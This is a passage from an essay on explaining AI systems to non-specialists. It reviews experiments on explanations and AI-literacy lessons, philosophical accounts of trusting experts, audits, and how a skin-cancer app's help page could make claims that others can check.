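This alertness is useful if contradictions are a sign of wrong answers. In this experiment they were not, because Theta's inconsistent answers were right as often as its consistent ones. In ordinary use they may be, and a user who spots a contradiction at least has a reason to look further. The machine video did not help people with answers that were wrong but consistent, which are the most likely to fool them.

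The videos influenced people's beliefs less after they had used the model. Among viewers of the companion video, those who rated the models' cognitive capacities before working with Theta gave them 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. Ratings from viewers of the tool video fell similarly, from 5.33 to 4.79. The impression a user gets from an explanation may therefore matter less once she has seen the system at work, at least if its faults are visible.

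### Lessons in how a chatbot learns

Even if a five-minute video does little, a proper lesson might do more. *AI literacy* is the knowledge and skill people need to use AI systems and judge them critically. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a game in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, then imitate good answers, then choose the answer that would score higher. After each choice, they see their loss or reward change and read a short explanation of an idea such as hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

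After excluding people who failed attention checks or exceeded interaction limits, the researchers had 274 participants in the United States, of whom 141 had played the game and 133 had watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and one helped with a hotel booking while favouring certain "featured" hotels.

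The players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for the video's viewers. Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among the players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the viewers, and these drops did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The game therefore made people feel more knowledgeable about AI without affecting their trust more than a history lesson did. Trust may have fallen in both groups because both lessons discussed the limitations of AI.

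The game did change behaviour. The players' odds of complying with the chatbot were 42% lower than those of the video's viewers. The relative drop in probability is smaller. If half of the viewers had complied, for instance, about 37% of the players would have. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with a reduction in odds of anywhere between 4% and 65%.

This helps someone facing a swindler, but the players were also less likely to donate to a real charity or to book a featured hotel. Pooling the three situations hides the difference between resisting a bad request and resisting persuasion in general. The players may have distinguished between the requests. Among those who agreed to pay, players offered more than viewers to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But that comparison leaves out everyone who refused, so it may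 only reflect who remained in each group.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of understanding how a model learns. LLMimic included examples of manipulation, had players produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how a model can appeal to emotions. These parts might have worked just as well without the lesson on training. A help page that listed common tricks could protect people as effectively as one that explained next-word prediction.

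Fan, Ge and colleagues point out that researchers typically judge literacy tools only by how literate people say they have become. These ratings can rise because people have learned something or because they have become more confident, and the illusion of explanatory depth gives reason to expect that confidence accounts for some of the rise. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, had already studied the more useful question of how such lessons affect what people do with a model's output.

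In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, a review of the educational research, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) report that people with more AI literacy tend to trust opaque systems less, while people who see practical value in a system tend to rely on it more. A lesson that covers both what a system can do and how it fails could therefore push students both toward and away from trusting it. They want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal. For example, pupils could sort animal cards by hand, then draw a decision tree, and then program one.

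Current teaching rarely goes that far. Haritz and colleagues cite a survey of 126 school activities in which almost 60% of the entries on learning from labelled examples only had pupils use a finished model, press a button or put a model to work. In another survey, of 133 activities, only about 3% covered both the technical and social sides of the same algorithm. Haritz and colleagues' proposal is plausible, but they have not tested whether pupils who learn this way become better at telling when to rely on a system.

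### What the evidence supports

Most of these experiments show what people think or do within an hour of seeing an explanation once. Many participants were online workers whom researchers paid to concentrate, and who are probably more comfortable with technology than the average patient. They answered trivia questions or planned a stranger's lunch, so they had little to lose from mistakes. The woman with the mole has much more at stake and might read more carefully, but she might have forgotten the help page by the time she photographs another mole next year.

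The tests of behaviour also involved unusually bad advice. Theta was wrong half the time in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, whereas people mostly use systems that are right much more often. General suspicion does little harm when half the answers are wrong, but it can harm a patient by leading them to ignore a correct warning. Theta's answers also came from models that are now old. If newer chatbots contradict themselves less often, users will see fewer signs of error.

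Even so, the experiments give good reason not to treat reported trust or a feeling of understanding as evidence that an explanation works, because both can rise when the explanation is empty or the answer it supports is wrong. The experiments do not show that plain explanations are worse than technical ones in this respect. SHAP's numbers produced an illusion of understanding, and detailed explanations helped the retired officers no more than they helped lay people.

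The results are more encouraging when people get information they can use to judge a particular answer. They can follow a link to check it, or see from a contradiction that something is wrong. These results fit the case for telling patients where the skin app fails, because a warning such as "do not rely on it if your skin is dark" also applies to only some verdicts. But none of these experiments tested such a warning, so the case for it still rests mainly on argument.

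The company could get the missing evidence from its trial with test readers by randomly assigning them an empty page, the reassuring page or the candid one, and recording which of the app's verdicts they followed. If the candid page works, its readers should follow fewer wrong verdicts on dark skin and just as many right verdicts on pale skin. Repeating the test a month later, without showing the page again, would show how much of the warning they had retained.

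## Why a non-specialist should believe the explanation

A trial with test readers would show whether patients can use the candid page, but it wouldn't give them a reason to believe it. The woman with the mole did not see the tests, so she has to take the company's word for how many melanomas the app missed, including those on dark skin.

A non-specialist who believes a company's explanation of its app is relying on what philosophers call *testimony*, and this seems to start a regress. She read the explanation to find out whether to trust the app, but now she has to trust the company that wrote it. If the company shows her a certificate, she has to trust whoever issued that. The explanation may also seem unnecessary, because if she already trusts the company enough to believe it, the company could simply have told her that the app is reliable.

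But the patient may trust the company more on some matters than on others. A used-car buyer may believe the dealer about the number of previous owners, because the registration papers would show it, and still doubt that the price is a bargain. Similarly, the patient can believe the company's count of missed melanomas without accepting its opinion that the app is safe for her. The explanation is useful if believing it takes less trust than believing the company's conclusion.

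### How a novice can judge an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig thinks a layperson's reliance on an expert can only be blind. Tyler Burge thinks people are entitled to accept what others present as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. By Burge's principle, the patient may believe the help page by default. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) leaves open whether this default exists, because what people learn about a speaker can outweigh it. He imagines a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The man can reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded.

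A default does not help when two experts disagree, such as when the company recommends its app and a dermatologist warns against it. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A patient could look for all five when judging the makers of an AI system.

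She can't assess most of the arguments, but she can sometimes tell whether one side has answered the other. Suppose the dermatologist objects that the company tested its app only on pictures taken in good hospital lighting. The company would meet the objection by replying with results from phone pictures, but not by replying that two million people use the app. This evidence is fairly weak, because a practised spokesman can seem to win an argument he should have lost. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen cites research showing that juries typically trust a display of confidence more than real expertise.

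*Agreement* counts for more when experts reach their opinions independently. Suppose each reviewer praises nine in ten good apps and three in ten bad ones, and the patient initially thinks the app is as likely to be good as bad. One favourable review raises the probability that it is good to 75%. A second, by someone who tested the app separately, raises it to 90%. If the second reviewer only repeats the first one's opinion, the probability stays at 75%. Ten websites that rewrite the same press release give her no more evidence than the press release alone.

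She may also find an *appraisal* of the developers by someone who can judge them, such as a medical regulator or a hospital that examined the app before recommending it. Qualifications are a less direct kind of appraisal. She can learn more from a dermatologist's qualifications than from the developers', because someone with an excellent doctorate in machine learning may know little about melanomas.

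The company earns money when people use the app, so its *interests* are a reason to doubt its praise. They are also a reason to believe the sentence about dark skin, since the company has little to gain from inventing a fault that drives customers away. Critics can have interests too, for instance if they sell a rival app.

A *track record* is useful because people can often recognise a correct prediction that they could not have made themselves. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when predicted. The patient needs a record of the company's statements as well as the app's results. If the company once announced a fault before anyone else had found it, she has some reason to believe its next announcement. If the Vienna court was right about "equal weighting", people have a reason to doubt Dun & Bradstreet Austria's next explanation.

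Collecting this evidence takes time, and using it well takes some knowledge of the subject. The patient may not know, for example, whether two reviewers worked independently. Nguyen accepts Alex Guerrero's argument that the public as a whole cannot solve the problem of identifying experts. A patient might manage this for one app, but she couldn't do it for every system that her bank, employer and phone company use.

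### Leaving the checking to auditors

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, start from this problem of scale. Most people don't choose the AI systems they are subject to and may not notice them, so they cannot form a considered opinion of each one. Knowles and Richards argue that the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for developing and using AI and the people and resources that enforce those rules.

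Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to describe what such an institution needs. People must be able to interpret its symbols, as hospital patients recognise a doctor by the white coat. Its members must see that breaking the rules has consequences, and someone must have the power to impose them. For AI, this would mean a shared understanding of what "trustworthy" requires, public decisions about whether systems meet that standard, and auditors with the authority to act on what they find in a company's documents. The documents would be for the auditors, because Knowles and Richards see little reason to think the public could interpret them.

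On this view, members of the public need to know that someone with the right skills can examine an AI system and enforce a judgement, rather than how the system works. Knowles and Richards go further and suggest that explaining a system's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it might imply that people have to understand AI to protect themselves. Airline passengers might similarly lose trust if the crew gave them wiring diagrams before take-off.

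Knowles and Richards propose this but do not test it. The experiment on online advertisements by Kroeger and colleagues counts somewhat against it, since adding a short technical reason to an assurance such as a regulator's certificate increased trust. Knowles and Richards also limit their objection to public explanations of inner workings. They want the people who represent AI to be clear about what it can currently do and where its limits lie, which a good lay explanation includes.

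An auditor's approval can't replace this information, because the approval applies to the app as a whole. A medicine that regulators have approved may still come with a leaflet warning pregnant women not to take it. Similarly, an approved app may still need its warning about dark skin.

Von Eschenbach (2021) draws a related conclusion in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*: we should focus on making the "socio-technical context" around AI trustworthy, and not just the technology. The skin app's context could include the doctors who labelled the photographs, the managers who chose the cut-off and the clinics that see the patients it flags.

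Institutions give the patient better-informed people to rely on, but these people can also win trust that they don't deserve. An auditor may be careless, or may hope to work for the company one day. Nguyen points out that appointing expert regulators only moves the problem, because the public then has to decide whether to trust the regulators.

### When explanation runs out of time

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* uses a mathematical model to argue that explanation can fail even between ideal partners. An explainer wants to convey an idea that the listener lacks, and has to connect it to something they both know. Both are honest, communicate perfectly and gain equally from success. But the explainer doesn't know which of his concepts the listener shares, so he has to try them one at a time.

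The paper gives the example of an engineer explaining a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to a doctor. The engineer could compare it to asking for several second opinions, which the doctor would understand at once. If he starts with the mathematics instead, the consultation may end before he thinks of the comparison.

If the explainer has *N* concepts and the listener shares *K* of them, the expected number of attempts is *N*/(*K* + 1). An explainer with 300 concepts needs 30 attempts on average if the listener shares nine of them, and 100 if the listener shares two. An explainer who knows more therefore needs more attempts to find common ground if the number of shared concepts stays the same.

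The partners also have to decide when to give up. Suppose they have no idea how much they share and consider every amount equally likely. The first attempt then has a one in two chance of success. Each failure suggests that they share less, so the chance falls to one in three after the first failure and one in four after the second. They should stop once the effort of another attempt outweighs its expected benefit. If that effort equals a tenth of what success is worth, they should stop after nine failures, when the chance has fallen to one in eleven, even if the tenth attempt would have worked.

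At that point, the listener may have to accept the idea on trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* calls this an inferior substitute, because people who accept an idea without an explanation cannot adapt it to new situations or teach it properly to others. It warns that a chatbot could win people's trust with glib explanations and that they would then ask for fewer real ones. It recommends that AI systems earn trust through independent verification and a record of success in a particular field, as calculators have done.

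The model shows that time can run out, but not that trust is then justified. The listener could reject the idea or ask someone to test it instead of trusting it. Real listeners can shorten the search by saying what they already know, which the model doesn't allow. A company writing a help page can also try twenty comparisons on test readers and give every later patient the one that worked best.

### Explainers with something to gain

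Real explainers may not want the same things as their listeners. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A company that develops a skin-cancer system with the doctors who will use it has good reason to give them helpful explanations. A bank that has refused a loan has reason to give an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it. The woman with the phone app is somewhere in between, because the app's maker wants to find melanomas but also to keep her as a customer.

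Bordt and colleagues studied explanations of single decisions, including those produced by LIME and SHAP, and found that whoever provides them has a lot of choice. In a standard credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person's result. A bank could therefore tell an applicant that larger savings would have changed the decision, and omit an equally correct explanation that mentions her age.

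They also trained one model on breast-cancer data until it was 96% accurate, and another of the same kind on data with random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart. A patient who saw only the explanation would have had little chance of noticing that the second model was worthless.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner cannot check whether the company gave the right one. An examiner who can run the system should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. They add that an explanation can raise trust only if people can test it, perhaps with an expert's help. Explainers also have more reason to be truthful, they argue, if they will still be around when a false explanation is discovered.

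A company that describes its whole system can also choose what to say, as the reassuring help page showed. It can leave out how many of the 20 melanomas on dark skin the app flagged, but if it publishes the number, an auditor can check it. That number has a correct value, even if nobody can establish the one true reason for a score of 0.3.

### What experts lose by explaining themselves

Making developers justify everything they do in terms the public can follow may do harm. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that demands for transparency encourage evasions and half-truths. Nguyen argues that such demands can also make experts worse at their work, because outsiders often cannot understand an expert's real reasons. For example, a skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby needs urgent help without being able to state a rule behind her judgment.

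Nguyen describes three ways experts may respond to such demands. The paediatrician could invent an acceptable reason for the paperwork, treat babies only when she can give an acceptable reason, or stop using her trained judgement and follow the official criteria. The last response damages her expertise the most.

Public measures can have this effect on whole organisations. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, long relied mainly on how little they spent on overheads such as staff and offices. Donors could easily understand this measure, but it pushed charities to employ too few people to do their work well. Similarly, if the makers of the skin app had to publish only the share of melanomas it flagged, they could raise that figure by lowering the cut-off, but the app would then frighten more people with harmless moles.

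Nguyen still thinks that outsiders sometimes have a strong claim to transparency. His example is COMPAS, a system that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its design involves choosing between different ideas of fairness, and machine-learning specialists have no special authority on that choice. Similarly, setting the skin app's cut-off means deciding how many unnecessary appointments are worth one extra melanoma found. Engineers are not the best judges of that, though they may be the best judges of how many layers the network needs.

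Experts keep more freedom if outsiders judge their results rather than every step of their reasoning. This works best where there is a sign of success that outsiders can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. Nguyen calls this a *litmus test*. Donors mistook low overheads for such a test. The skin app has a better one, because a laboratory can determine whether a mole is a melanoma. Choosing a fair sample of patients still takes expertise, so an auditor should do it.

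### A page that others can check

The company could use its help page to make commitments about results. Suppose a hospital agrees to repeat its test every year, and the company rewrites the page:

"This app checks for melanoma and no other skin cancer. It learned from photographs that doctors had labelled. In our last test, it flagged 950 of 1,000 melanomas and 200 of 1,000 harmless moles. It flagged only 12 of the 20 melanomas on dark skin, so do not rely on it if your skin is dark. Keep rulers out of the picture, because they can cause false alarms. If you photograph a mole twice in good light, you should almost always get the same result. A university hospital repeats our test every year with new photographs. If the app misses more than 80 of 1,000 melanomas, we will withdraw it."

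| The company's statement | Who can check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A second picture in good light almost always gives the same result. | Any user | Results that keep changing |
| The app flagged 950 of 1,000 melanomas. | The hospital or another auditor | Many more misses in new photographs |
| Doctors labelled the training photographs. | An auditor with access to the company's records | Labels from people without medical training |
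| The company will withdraw the app if it misses too many melanomas. | Regulators, journalists and patients' groups | An app still on sale after failing the test |

A single patient can't refute the accuracy figure, because an app that catches 95% of melanomas will still miss some. But an auditor can test the figure on 100 new photographs of melanomas. An app that really catches 95% will miss 12 or more in fewer than one in 200 such tests, while an app that catches only 80% will miss that many in about 99 of every 100. A test of this size can therefore expose a large exaggeration, but detecting a small one would take many more photographs.

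The figure for dark skin is much less certain, because flagging 12 of 20 melanomas is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. The hospital should therefore collect more photographs of dark skin.

The patient can benefit from these checks without doing any herself. Suppose the company could earn a million pounds by exaggerating the app's accuracy, but would lose 20 million if someone exposed it. Exaggerating would then pay only if the chance of exposure were below 5%. A company that writes only "it finds look-alikes" takes no such risk, because nobody could say what result would prove that claim wrong.

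The explanation is also useful because an auditor can learn from it what to measure, and a patient can learn when to see a doctor instead. Neither can learn this from "You can rely on this app." Even someone who agrees with Baron that a good record can justify trust without an explanation needs the company to say what the record covers.

The regress becomes less serious, though it doesn't disappear. The patient still has to believe that the hospital exists and reports its results honestly. But she no longer depends on the company alone, because the hospital, the regulator, journalists and rival companies could also catch a false figure. Nguyen describes a similar chain, which he takes from Philip Kitcher. People can see that bridges stay up, so they trust engineers, who trust materials scientists, who trust physicists. The patient could start from her own doctor, whose advice she has been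 able to judge for years, and who can ask a dermatologist about the app. Nguyen admits that such a chain still leaves her vulnerable, without a guarantee.

The company may also start to focus on the published figures and neglect everything else. Publishing the false alarms beside the missed melanomas helps, because a lower cut-off would improve one number and worsen the other. The hospital should also run tests the company did not choose, for instance on tattooed skin or pictures from cheap phones.

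All this depends on somebody doing the checking. If the hospital stops repeating the test and the company leaves its page unchanged, the patient has only the company's word for the figure of 950, and should treat it like a claim in an advertisement. She still has good reason to believe the warning about dark skin, because the company had no reason to make it up.
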